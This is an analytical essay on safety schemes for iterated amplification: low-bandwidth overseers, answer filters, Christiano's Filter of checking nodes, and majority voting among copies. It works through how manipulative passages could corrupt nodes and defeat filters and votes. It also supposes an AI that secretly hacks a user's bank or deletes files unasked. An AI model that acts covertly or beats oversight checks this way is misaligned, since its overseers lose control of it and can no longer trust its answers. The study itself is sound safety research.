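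In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai extended the translation argument from a specialised skill to the qualities that are supposed to make the tree trustworthy. To split a request helpfully, a node must work out what it means, which is a kind of translation. People with a shallow grasp of ordinary language often miss its ambiguities, so an overseer who has learned language only in small pieces would take requests too literally without realising it.

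The bridge review can go wrong in this way without any manipulation. Suppose the supplier's table lists the stress at which each batch of steel broke, which is higher than its yield strength, and only a paragraph above the table explains this. Isolation removes the paragraph. The contractor leaf receives "480" under the heading "strength" and reports that the batch meets the requirement of 355, although the steel might start to deform at 310. An engineer reading the whole page would know which kind of strength the number referred to.

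Staying corrigible draws on similar knowledge. Wei Dai considered what he does when he tries to be helpful and keep someone else in control, and found roughly three steps. He forms a picture of that person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the person's values and, above all, leaves them in control. He could not explain how he does most of this, just as a translator cannot explain their choice of words.

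If nodes read large pieces of text, something in the text may corrupt them, and the model then learns from corrupted overseers. But if they read only small pieces, they can't use what they know about people. A person who supplies that knowledge from outside has the same problem, because he can also encounter a corrupting message in a large piece and can't apply his own judgement to a small one. Wei Dai also asked what the tree contributed at that point. If its lowest nodes only do literal-minded work, training a model directly on the outside sources might be simpler.

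Part of the disagreement was about the word "corrigible". Wei Dai gave the example of asking an AI to make money, and the AI secretly hacking into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it kept the hacking secret because it knew Dai would otherwise stop it. He thought a competent system could easily avoid this mistake, and that a system which remained open to correction could recover from such mistakes and improve. Such recovery depends on the system telling its user what it has done, since the user can't object to hacking he doesn't know about.

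Wei Dai agreed that he had misunderstood Christiano's use of the word. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive, and said he had no simple definition of corrigibility himself. He hoped to start with a core that never works against the user and gets better at understanding the user as amplification proceeds. Wei Dai replied that until it had improved, such a system would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or make far more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant. He thought its understanding of people would depend mostly on the capacity of the trained model, and less on the early rounds of amplification.

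Saunders described the trade-off by separating two things people might mean by corrigibility: a guarantee that the system never deliberately aims at a bad outcome, and enough competence to produce outcomes that leave the user in control. Tightly restricting what nodes can read may preserve the guarantee but leave them without the competence, and letting them read freely may do the reverse. Saunders did not know whether any setting in between would give enough of both. Christiano's definition mainly covers the guarantee, but a city that wants a safe bridge also needs the system to be competent.

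Wei Dai ended by asking how much an impoverished overseer could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and compete with harmful AI systems. Both sides had only intuition to rely on. Wei Dai wanted experiments but suspected the relevant skills would appear only after far more amplification than a near-term project could manage.

### Dividing a task without losing sight of the user

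The two questions that led to the user's deleted files, "What does the user want?" and "What action is best according to those values?", are a good test of how easily people can learn to split tasks corrigibly. Wei Dai and Saunders both misunderstood Christiano's warning about them. Wei Dai assumed that the description of the user's values would include any uncertainty about them, and that whoever answered the second question would account for that uncertainty.

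Christiano replied that including the uncertainty is not enough. Suppose deleting the files is worth 1 to a user who wants them gone and −2 to a user who doesn't, and there is a 70 per cent chance that he wants them gone. A node might treat this description as a fixed goal made up of seven parts of one set of values and three parts of the other. Deleting the files then scores

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1,

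which is better than the 0 for leaving them alone, so the node deletes them. It gains nothing by asking the user, because his answer can't change a fixed goal. If the node instead treats the description as a guess about a particular person, it can ask him first and delete the files only if he agrees. That scores

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7,

minus the small cost of bothering him. Christiano's preferred wording, which presents the values as a best guess, leads to the second calculation because it keeps the person in view.

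Saunders suggested that the original split goes wrong when the node answering the second question has a better model of the user than the node answering the first. He thought the split might be acceptable if the first node's model was at least as good, or if the second node did not search too hard for the best action. Christiano replied that the second question would never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and a very mild search. The split is fine for predictions, such as which action the user would probably consider best, as long as nobody treats them as instructions.

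Even the smallest parts of a plan need the same care. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano gave the example of a node that has to make the user some toast. It should ask for the fastest corrigible way to do so, rather than simply the fastest way, or have other nodes weigh the pros and cons of each method while they devise it. If a node working backwards from its goal finds that the next step is to stop the user from interfering, it should recognise that something is wrong.

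Isolation makes this recognition harder. A node that receives "Is [x] faster than [y]?" can't tell that [x] involves disconnecting the smoke alarm unless it opens the reference. The tree could send every plan to another node with the question "Does [x] make it harder for the user to intervene?", but its designers would have to think of that question beforehand. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible, and he suspected that readers had misunderstood his latest explanation too. This is some evidence for Wei Dai's view, because a node that sees ten words is unlikely to work out by itself what two careful readers can miss with the whole argument in front of them.

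### A table in place of the overseer

Saunders observes that a table of answers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, which helps to show how much of the person's judgement is left. Even if the overseer would sometimes vary his answers, the table could store several for each message, with one chosen at random. With a table at each node, any common sense in the tree must come from the table's entries or from the way the tree combines them. When we imagine a person at each node instead, we can easily credit the tree with all his common sense, including the parts he never gets a chance to use.

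Saunders concluded that with low-bandwidth oversight, people work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from the result, rather than learning to reason from people. This gives up one attraction of copying a person, which was that the system would approach problems in a familiar way and produce fewer strange solutions.

Wei Dai asked why anyone would then use people as "human transistors" when a computer could run the same procedure. Saunders answered that instructing a person in words is much easier than writing a formal algorithm, although the result is harder to verify. His example was that preparing someone to say what a word could mean in different sentences takes far less effort than compiling a dictionary. Wei Dai was unconvinced, since dictionaries already exist. Christiano thought a table of human answers could still contain much more than anyone could program by hand. But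 he thought it mattered more that amplification might turn a correct but impossibly slow procedure into one fast enough to use. That advantage would remain even without a person in the procedure.

Recognising images seems a hard case for a table, because people do it at a glance and can't explain how. Christiano tested it with a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher who was working on debate between AI systems. Two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes this, the first supports it with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest debater could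 win quite easily, and that a tree could classify the image by following the same steps in reverse.

The judge's part fits in a very small table, because with sixteen shades of grey a pixel has only sixteen possible values. But the debaters saw the whole image and used ordinary eyesight to decide which claims were worth making. A tree of small questions has no such view, so it has to search for the ear first. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are about 500 billion ways to choose one pixel as the tip of an ear and two others as the ends of its sides. A sensible search would avoid most of these, but its designers would have to specify how. The game is therefore good evidence that small questions are enough to check a claim about an image, but much weaker evidence that they are enough to find the right claim.

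### Can an isolated tree compete?

Christiano later noted, without giving a reason, that meta-execution "on its own can't work". The translation example, which he elsewhere called a tight impossibility argument, is reason enough. If a person can use a skill only when they see the whole input, no arrangement of nodes that each see a small part can recover that skill. The tree has to learn it again, and careful splitting does not guarantee that it can do so safely.

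Some learning also seems to require trial and error. Christiano imagined a random circuit of twenty logic gates inside a closed box. Someone who can only try inputs and observe outputs will eventually have to guess circuits and check them, however clever he is. A tree in this position may arrive at a rule that predicts well for unknown reasons. It then needs a way to confirm that the rule is safe, which was also the difficulty with predicting the properties of molecules.

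Wei Dai concluded that iterated amplification could be safe if it split tasks finely enough, or match the best AI systems if it didn't, but could not do both. Christiano had a narrower aim. He wanted a safe counterpart to certain training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The enormous size of the imagined tree need not matter, because only the distilled model has to be fast. He regarded copying a human expert's skill as a separate problem, since an expert is a useful source of data that may also do harm, and he did not think it especially important. But if the expert is a translator, for example, the builder of a rival system can train it on the translator's work, and customers will compare the translations.

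When people can spell out the reasoning, as in checking whether 310 is less than 355, isolation may require more computation but do little other harm. When skill depends on taking in a whole sentence, page or person's situation, a low-bandwidth tree will probably do worse than a system that reads everything. This seems more likely given the language models developed since this debate, because much of their ability comes from using the surrounding text. Nobody has proved that the gap must remain, and when Wei Dai last heard, Christiano still gave even odds between low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers.

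Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on related training schemes, thought in 2019 that a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, though he said it would be nice if it worked. He preferred to deal with strange or harmful inputs by filtering what passes through the tree.

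## Filtering answers before they are read

Isolation would keep the contractor leaf from reading the supplier's passage. With an answer filter, the leaf can read the whole page, including the paragraph that explains which kind of strength the table lists. Something on the page may still corrupt the leaf, and the filter is meant to stop a corrupted answer before it reaches the steel node.

A filter can limit an answer's length or form, reject all answers on certain subjects, or have another node read and judge the answer. A philosopher who reviewed the problem recommended combining all of these and concluded that manipulative questions were a tractable problem for HCH. One critic replied that this overstated how well the remedies would work.

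### Short answers and fixed forms

Suppose the contractor leaf reads several pages of argument that turn it against its task. If it is allowed to send back only one sentence, it can't pass those pages on, and would have to corrupt the steel node with a sentence of its own. The main danger to each node is then what it finds in its own research.

The philosopher thought six common English words would be safe, and suggested that readers check this intuition by recalling the shortest argument that ever changed their minds about a question of values. Few people will recall one as short as six words. But the arguments they recall came from ordinary exchanges with other people, so this test is weak evidence about a sentence that a powerful search has selected for its effect.

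A limit of 280 characters, the length of a post on Twitter, allows some 10⁸⁴ different messages, because English carries very roughly one bit per character and 280 characters therefore carry about 280 bits. Christiano no longer felt safe at 10³⁰ possible messages, or about 100 bits. Saunders assumes in his table that English is more predictable. At his rate, the same message, of about fifty words, would carry nearer 130 bits, which is still above Christiano's 100-bit level.

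The limit also applies to each message separately, but a node reads many messages. Ten replies of 280 characters add up to about 500 words, and a first reply such as "Eleven pass, but ask how the twelfth was tested" would probably get the steel node to ask for the second. A critic who raised this possibility agreed that converting someone through such short messages would be difficult, but was much less sure that it was implausible. A stricter filter could limit the total length of everything a node reads, or make the node choose all its questions before it sees any reply. The second rule would be a significant restriction, because the overseer in iterated amplification normally reads one answer before choosing the next question.

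Restricting the form of an answer can help more than restricting its length. If the contractor leaf may return only a three-digit number for each batch, it cannot include an appeal or a threat. But it can still return 370 for the batch that reached 310, and the uncorrupted steel node will then approve weak steel. The same rule would also stop an honest leaf from adding that the numbers are breaking strengths.

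Shorter messages also make the tree larger. At six words per message, the nodes are close to Saunders's low-bandwidth overseers and have the same trouble with translation and with understanding what a user wants. The critic complained that the review recommended the restriction without mentioning these problems.

### A rulebook for the person being copied

Since the tree learns from a person's answers, its builders can also change how he answers. In the philosopher's scheme, he follows a rulebook while producing the training data. Under its rules, he cannot run open-ended computer searches, and he may have to reply that he is "unable to safely answer" any question about politics or decision theory. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, covers threats and bargaining. The hope is that a model trained on his answers will follow the same rules.

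The original tree is a function f: Q → A from questions to answers. The rulebook replaces it with f′: Q → A\*, where A\* contains every answer in A and one error message. By design, f′ is less capable than f, because it returns the error message for many questions that f would have attempted.

The ban on open-ended searches is meant to keep the tree from producing its own manipulative text. For example, a node that ran a powerful theorem prover might receive a threat with an apparently valid proof. The philosopher argued that people don't have to foresee every such danger if they rule out areas much larger than the known dangers. Ordinary human thinking should be fairly safe, because people have produced few texts that convert careful readers, but nobody can say the same of computer searches in general.

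This argument works for a tree that does about as much thinking as people have already done. But only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and HCH has no size limit. The rulebook also doesn't protect against an outsider's search, though the philosopher assumed that no adversary with AI assistance had access to the tree.

A rule against certain subjects is also hard to apply safely, because a node that has to read a question to see that it is political has already been exposed to any manipulation in it. A simple program could search for forbidden words instead, but it would miss questions that avoid them and might block harmless ones, such as an engineer's question about a party wall (a wall shared by two buildings).

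The builders also can't be sure that the model has learned the rule they intended. During training, the person may never face a case with a very strong reason to break the rulebook. A model that would always obey it and a model that would break it in such a case can then give identical answers throughout training. The person ought to break a fixed rulebook sometimes, so it isn't obvious which model is better. The philosopher accepted this objection and came to think that iterated amplification can't be safe without good tools for inspecting what a model has learned.

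### What should the tree refuse to discuss?

A ban on politics would soon affect even the bridge review. No bridge is perfectly safe, so a reviewer must know how much risk of collapse the city will accept and how much it would spend to reduce that risk. If the ban keeps these questions out of the tree, someone outside has to answer them before the tree can be used to judge whether the design is safe.

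The critic was concerned about a much larger version of this. Moral and social progress seem unavoidably political, so a tree with this rule would speed up science and engineering but not help people decide how to use them. People already worry that their technical abilities are growing faster than their wisdom, and the critic asked whether they would have to give up hope of AI helping with that.

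The philosopher thought so, at least at first. He said people reason hopelessly badly about politics, and the first system should stick to the kind of research they do well. That research could produce a second, better-designed system, which might help with politics later. This order makes sense if the tree's only task is to design its successor. If people also use the tree for other technical work, it will widen the gap the critic described until the second system is built.

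Decision theory is harder to postpone because people have to respond when a rival makes a threat or a possible partner proposes a deal, whether or not their AI system will discuss it. The philosopher found this objection more worrying, since designing the second system would probably also require a good deal of decision theory. He hoped the tree could do the necessary work while avoiding the most dangerous areas, as careful human researchers had done, but he called his own answer inadequate. Once the tree may discuss some decision theory, something has to judge each question on its content instead of simply banning the topic.

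### Nodes that inspect other nodes

The review calls judging content *thought policing*. Extra nodes read the working of other nodes and remove from the tree any that show signs of having turned against the task. The idea comes from a 2019 post by Christiano, which Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter a year later. Christiano was worried about ideas competing to spread through an enormous tree. Among 10¹⁰⁰ copies of a person, this competition could produce much stronger selection than the evolution that produced humans.

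His defence consists of two procedures that call each other. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, but has every answer checked before releasing it, and Filter does the checking. For the contractor leaf, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The leaf writes its answer. The tree keeps a transcript, which records the question, any sub-questions and all the answers.
2. Filter asks filtered-HCH for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript. A good reply would be that the supplier's table shows a batch at 310 and the answer says that all twelve pass.
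3. Filter asks filtered-HCH whether, given this argument, it should treat the transcript as problematic.
4. Filter carries out the check three times and goes by the majority.
5. If the majority finds a problem, the steel node receives the symbol ⟂, which stands for a blank, instead of the answer.

The leaf trusts the answers to its own sub-questions, but Filter treats everything in the transcript as possibly hostile. The checks use filtered-HCH, so they are checked in turn, and each round of checks must have a smaller budget than the last or the process would never end. The philosopher estimated that thought policing would roughly double the work of answering a question. That seems right for one inspector per node, but three checks of two questions each, with further checks on those, would take more work.

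A filter can work only if it detects whatever a corrupted node has noticed. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to write original fiction but copies from an obscure book. Its overseer may be cleverer than the system, but will miss the copying unless it can search every book. Christiano wanted an overseer that is *universal*, meaning that we would trust its reports over the beliefs of any program in the class it oversees. (The word is also used in a different sense, for whether weak overseers can become arbitrarily capable.) A process that tries to manipulate the tree must in some sense know why its attempt could succeed. If filtered-HCH is universal with respect to that process, it knows this too and can block the answer.

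The Alignment Newsletter points out that a system could earn trust under this definition by giving arguments that are convincing but invalid. Shah thought, but was not sure, that the remedy was to let people read only a small, secure set of inputs and to use Filter as well. If so, Filter depends on a kind of trust that itself depends partly on Filter.

### When three checks are better than one

The case for repeating the check is strongest when nodes fail by chance. Suppose a computation with a certain budget becomes malicious with probability ε, whatever its input, and filtered-HCH needs k times that budget. Each check then goes wrong with probability about kε. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks go wrong, which has a probability of about

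3(kε)² = 3k²ε².

Shah's summary gives k²ε², which omits the factor of 3 for the three pairs of checks that might fail. With ε at one in a million and k at 10, a single check fails once in 100,000 times, and a majority of the three fails about three times in ten billion. Voting works well here because the checks answer a yes-or-no question. If three honest nodes were asked for an essay on the steel, they would write different essays, and there would be no majority.

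A manipulative passage breaks the assumption behind this calculation. If the supplier's text misleads each check 90 per cent of the time, then even if those failures are otherwise independent, it misleads at least two of the three

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

of the time. Taking a majority has made the filter slightly worse than a single check. The check is exposed because it has to compare the leaf's answer with the document, and the document contains the passage.

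Christiano hoped that, in this harder case, a malicious process would have to run on top of well-intentioned people. Only a small part of the computation would then be malicious, and a version of filtered-HCH too small to run the process might detect it. Shah said he particularly did not understand this part. He wanted a concrete example of how something malicious could run on top of HCH when every person in it reads only safe inputs.

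One possible example is the input that leads honest nodes through an attacker's program one harmless step at a time. A checker with the whole transcript might notice that the answers add up to a procedure nobody asked for, which would make Filter a useful complement to isolation. But to stay safe, the checker would also have to examine the transcript in small pieces, so it would need a way to recognise the pattern without seeing much of it at once.

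Saunders suggested screening questions before a node reads them. Two AI assistants would argue in front of a human judge about whether a question was too manipulative to read. In theory, the first assistant does best by telling the truth, because the other would expose a lie. A critic objected that an assistant wins by persuading the judge in any way that works, so the judge is exposed to the same risk of manipulation that the screening was meant to remove. The judge can avoid reading the question itself, but has to read two skilled arguments about it.

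The philosopher took Christiano to believe that deliberate defences would keep winning as the tree grew, because they use computing power more efficiently than accidental dangers do. This is a good reason for optimism about accidents, but it doesn't show that defenders have an advantage over a supplier who rewrites his passage until it gets past the checks, since his effort is deliberate too.

A later proposal for making Filter more precise suggested that it should use information from well outside the concerns of the tree it checks. In the example, a tree devoted to social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this scores highly on all its measures. A filter that consults health records and literature would find that people would hate it. This extra information could help because checkers who are copies of the bridge reviewer and know only what he knows will share his blind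 spots. But the proposal gave no method for deciding which information was useful or what counted as a problem, and by its own account Filter barely existed yet.

### What a blocked answer costs

Any filter will sometimes block an honest answer. Suppose it does so 1 per cent of the time and a task needs 50 answers. The chance that all 50 get through is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so about two tasks in five lose at least one answer they needed. To get all 50 through 95 per cent of the time, the filter could block only about one honest answer in a thousand. The 1 per cent is an illustration, since these early proposals came with no measured error rates, though researchers have since tested filters on language models.

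In a large tree where manipulative answers are rare, nearly all blocked answers would be false alarms. The tree of 1,111,111 nodes sends about 1.1 million answers upwards, so a filter that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of honest answers would block about 11,000 of them. If one answer in a million is manipulative, the whole tree would contain about one real attack. Nobody could investigate every alarm carefully, and a blank in place of an answer would be only weak evidence of an attack.

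Chance errors are fairly easy to reduce. If a node asks a fresh copy whenever the filter blocks an answer, both attempts fail once in 10,000 times, and all 50 answers get through 99.5 per cent of the time. But the retry also gives a manipulative answer another chance to get through. A filter that misses 10 per cent of manipulative answers on one attempt would let one through 19 per cent of the time over two attempts.

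Retries don't help when the filter blocks an answer because of its content. A rule against advice would block the foundations node's honest recommendation to drill another borehole before building. A checker that treats alarming claims as suspect would be most likely to block a report of a serious fault, which is the answer the city most needs.

The steel node also needs a rule for handling an answer that the filter has blanked out. If it continues without the answer, the supplier can get the weak batch approved by making the honest report look manipulative so that the filter removes it. If it withholds approval until someone resolves the matter, the same trick only delays the bridge. The second rule is better for a safety review, though it would let a rival firm stop the project by planting suspicious text in the file.

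The philosopher expected a tree with all these filters to need much more computing power than an unfiltered one and to give no answer on some subjects. He concluded that people could not be counted on to use it instead of faster systems that answer everything. He also thought the slower method could reduce safety, because it would use up some of the lead that careful developers might need over less careful ones to get alignment right.

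## Redundancy: when voting among copies reduces failures

A filter can remove a bad answer from the tree, but the node that asked the question then receives a blank. If several nodes work on the same question, another node may supply a good answer. Christiano proposed such a scheme in 2016 for failures that happen by chance, which become more common when a tree splits up a task.

Suppose ten nodes work on a task, each fails 1 per cent of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time. If a model learns to imitate this group, and ten copies of the model form the next group, that group fails about 63 per cent of the time. If the original nodes fail only once in a million times, the failure rate still reaches about 63 per cent in the sixth round.

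Reliability amplification is an attempt to reverse this loss by combining nodes into a group that fails by chance less often than a single node. Christiano imagined a copy of himself who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He wanted a group of copies that would turn destructive on only one day in a billion.

### A majority of three

If a question has one right answer, the parent can take a majority of three nodes' answers, as Filter does with its checks. When each node fails independently with probability ε, exactly two fail with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) and all three with probability ε³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

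3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.03 per cent. If three voting nodes replace each of the ten nodes above, the group fails about 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single node.

More generally, splitting a task ten ways multiplies a small failure rate by about ten, and voting turns ε into about 3ε². Together they give about 30ε², which is less than ε when ε is below about 3 per cent. Nodes that fail 5 per cent of the time are too unreliable for voting to offset the splitting, because a group of ten would still fail 7 per cent of the time with voting.

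Voting triples the computation in each round, but distillation keeps this increase from compounding. Without distillation, each of the three voters would generate its own ten sub-questions, and a tree with six levels below the root would need 729 million nodes at the bottom instead of one million.

### Voting when the answers differ

Requests for advice or a plan may not produce any majority. Christiano's scheme for choosing a single action allows for this:

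1. Draw three agents at random.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

For example, three copies of the steel node might consider the weak batch. One proposes replacing it, another proposes testing it again, and the third, which has turned against the task, proposes accepting it. An ordinary vote would end in a tie, with one vote for each proposal. But the two honest nodes can see that replacing and retesting are both reasonable, so they approve both. Those proposals then have two approvals each, and accepting the batch has one.

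With probability about 3ε, one of the three agents is bad. Choosing a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of about ε, the same as with a single agent. Redundancy therefore helps only if the scheme selects good proposals more often than chance would. If the bad proposal is selected one time in ten, the failure rate falls to roughly 0.3ε, plus a much smaller term for cases with two bad agents.

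Even a small advantage can be enough, because groups of three can themselves vote in threes. A single vote would cut failures from one in a million to one in a billion only if the bad proposal won no more than about once in 3,000 times. If it won one time in ten at every stage, six stages would achieve the same reduction but require 729 agents.

Voting on a sequence of decisions is harder. Suppose the city wants to repair the old bridge over several months. One agent plans to strengthen the girders, another to add a pier, and the third to restrict traffic. If the group votes for the first agent's opening step, ordering steel plates, it has committed to a plan that only this agent fully understands. If that agent later fails, the other two can't easily continue the plan or tell whether its next step makes sense.

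The agents therefore need a consensus state, a shared version of the plan or understanding that a single agent would have kept internally. It must be good enough for the others to continue if one agent fails. Christiano thought it would also be enough for any two agents to build such a state, if the third could settle a later dispute between them. He used the simpler voting scheme in the code for ALBA, his early design for building capable agents in rounds.

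### Where ordinary fault tolerance falls short

Engineers have long used majority votes to protect computers from faulty components. If three processors add the same numbers, the working ones will agree. Christiano described three ways in which a group of reasoning agents differs from a set of redundant processors.

#### Many good answers

Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with good answers cannot reach agreement, three honest agents will usually end up with three different answers. A bad answer then stands out no more than a good one, so adding agents cannot reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent.

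*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a partial way around this for models whose answer probabilities can be computed. Its algorithm draws a candidate answer from one of *k* models at random, then computes each model's probability of giving that answer. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*, where *s* is the number of models presumed safe. After *R* rejections, it gives no answer.

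Suppose two of three models are presumed safe, and the three would give a particular answer 2, 2 and 5 per cent of the time. The two lowest figures average 2 per cent and all three average 3 per cent, so the algorithm accepts the answer two times in three. It never accepts an answer that only one model could give. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. They accept that this rule will discard brilliant answers from a lone "genius", because that model might be the malicious one.

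The algorithm works only if the safe models' likely answers overlap. Ten candidate answers will all be rejected about 0.1 per cent of the time if each has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, but about 90 per cent of the time if each has a 1 per cent chance. So the algorithm could work if the safe models all choose among the same 99 good answers, but it would rarely return an answer if each model tended to give different ones. The models must also differ in some way. Three identical copies would agree on the probability of every answer, so the algorithm would accept the first answer it drew, which would be the bad one 1 per cent of the time.

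#### An unusually able dissenter

Unlike a faulty processor, a bad agent can argue with the other two. Christiano's scheme requires balanced abilities, meaning that no agent is much better than the others at persuasion or planning. In his extreme example, each draw is either a friendly human or, with probability ε, a malicious superintelligence. Two humans deliberating with the superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted.

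The dissenter can do damage even if its own proposal loses. In the vote about the weak batch, the two honest proposals were tied at two approvals each, so the dissenter can decide which wins by approving one of them. If it foresees a subtle flaw in the proposal to test the batch again, it can make that proposal win. Honest agents as capable as the dissenter can guard against this by preferring the better proposal, but honest agents can't guard against flaws that only the dissenter can see.

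Asking three agents also makes it more likely that at least one is bad. With ε at 1 per cent, the chance rises from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent. If a single bad agent can always decide the result, voting nearly triples the failure rate.

#### Less time to think

Agents have to spend part of their time reading one another's proposals, criticising them and defending their own, whereas three processors can each do the whole calculation before anyone compares the results. A node that spends forty minutes of its two hours on this has only eighty minutes left for the question. The group may be more reliable but give worse advice, and Christiano did not know whether anything could make up for the lost time.

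### Can reliability keep up with capability?

Building larger groups increases capability and reduces reliability, while voting does the reverse. Suppose one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and makes failures R′ times as common. One round of reliability amplification makes failures R times less common but subtracts Δ from capability. A combination of rounds can improve both if

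Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability recovered. Logarithms appear because failure rates multiply from round to round, while changes in capability add up. (The R here has nothing to do with the limit on attempts in consensus sampling.)

For example, suppose each capability round adds 5 points and makes failures ten times as common, while each reliability round subtracts 4 points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two capability rounds and one reliability round then add 6 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. With base-10 logarithms, the condition is 5/1 > 4/2, which holds. If a capability round added only 1 point, the same three rounds would lose 2 points, and no other mixture of rounds would add points without making failures more common.

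In the best case, voting reduces ε to about 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε) and grows as failures become rarer. R is about 33 at a failure rate of 1 per cent and about 333,000 at one in a million. Once failures are rare enough, one round of voting can offset many rounds of capability, and the condition holds easily. If agents often fail to agree or to recognise bad proposals, R may stay roughly constant, and whether the condition holds depends on the actual figures.

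Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. The reliability of the human and of the training method also limits what voting can achieve. Christiano saw less need for voting if the model learned purely from rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer who gives the wrong reward 1 per cent of the time changes the average reward by at most 0.01, so the model should still learn to avoid very bad actions. But training that follows the rewards imprecisely could leave some chance of a bad decision, and larger groups would multiply that chance.

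### A question that misleads every copy

Voting among copies depends on failures that affect one agent but not the others. In Christiano's model, each draw produces either an agent that behaves well on every question or, with probability ε, an adversary. One reader found this puzzling because they expected a node to turn against its task because of something it read. If all inputs are too small to corrupt a node, it is unclear why any node would fail. Another reader pointed out that three identical agents can't usefully check one another, and Christiano agreed that the method relies on independence. Security amplification is meant to handle questions that reliably corrupt a node.

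A common-cause failure affects all the copies at once because the same input misleads each of them. Similarly, jurors who all hear the same forged testimony can deliberate carefully and vote independently but still reach the wrong verdict. Adding more jurors wouldn't fix this, because they would hear the same testimony.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyses majority voting in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible versions that fail on input x. At least two of three randomly chosen versions fail on that input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and the overall failure rate is the average of this figure over all inputs. The usual calculation averages θ first and then applies the formula, which is correct only if virtually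 every input is equally difficult.

Shared failures can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one pattern of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, a single version failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to reduce the failure rate to below one in a billion, but with shared failures, seventeen were needed. The pattern was hypothetical because hardly any data existed.

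Adding versions helps on inputs where θ is below one half and makes things worse where it is above. In one of their examples, 60 per cent of versions fail on a particular set of inputs. A majority of three then fails on those inputs with probability

3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648.

The same calculation applies to a tree of questions. The middle column below is for the case where 0.1 per cent of questions mislead every copy, and each copy independently fails 1 per cent of the time on the rest.

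| Copies voting | Each copy fails 1% of the time | 0.1% of questions mislead every copy | Each copy fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% | 68.3% |
| 21 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 82.6% |

In the middle column, three copies remove most of the failures that voting can ever remove. If a tree asks 1,000 such questions, the chance that at least one of them misleads every copy is

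1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Adding more copies does not reduce this 63 per cent. If none of the 1,000 questions were misleading, having nine copies vote on each would reduce the chance of even one wrong answer to about one in 80,000.

The 63 per cent figure applies only if misleading questions turn up at random, but a supplier who puts his passage in the file ensures that one will. His success then depends on how likely the passage is to sway a copy, and a low average failure rate on ordinary questions is little guide to that.

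Similar results appear in the theory of juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that Condorcet's classic argument has two controversial conclusions: larger groups are more reliable, and very large ones become infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the assumption of independent voters with weaker assumptions and concluded that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Eckhardt and Lee's 60 per cent example shows that even the claim that large crowds are better needs some guarantee that most voters get most questions right.

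A common shorthand for dependence is the effective number of votes. If every pair of *N* votes has correlation ρ, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation ρ of 0.25, fifteen votes are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than four. This is useful for comparing panels, but Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation could describe failures that depend on the input. A panel can do well on nearly every question and still be useless on the manipulative one the supplier wrote.

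The parent can use a rule other than majority vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that shared errors can change the best number of votes to require, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the supplier's passage sways each copy 60 per cent of the time, independently. A majority of three approves the weak batch 64.8 per cent of the time, but all three approve it only 21.6 per cent of the time. A rule that stops the bridge whenever one copy objects would therefore catch the weak batch 78.4 per cent of the time. It would also stop sound bridges more often, about 3 per cent of the time if each copy independently raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If the passage sways every copy, both rules approve the weak batch.

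### Different people, models and wordings

Voting could prevent more failures if the copies were less alike. A tree might use several people instead of one, since a passage that exploits one person's fears may not affect a colleague. This would lower θ for any attack that relies on a personal weakness. But people share many weaknesses and make the same honest mistakes.

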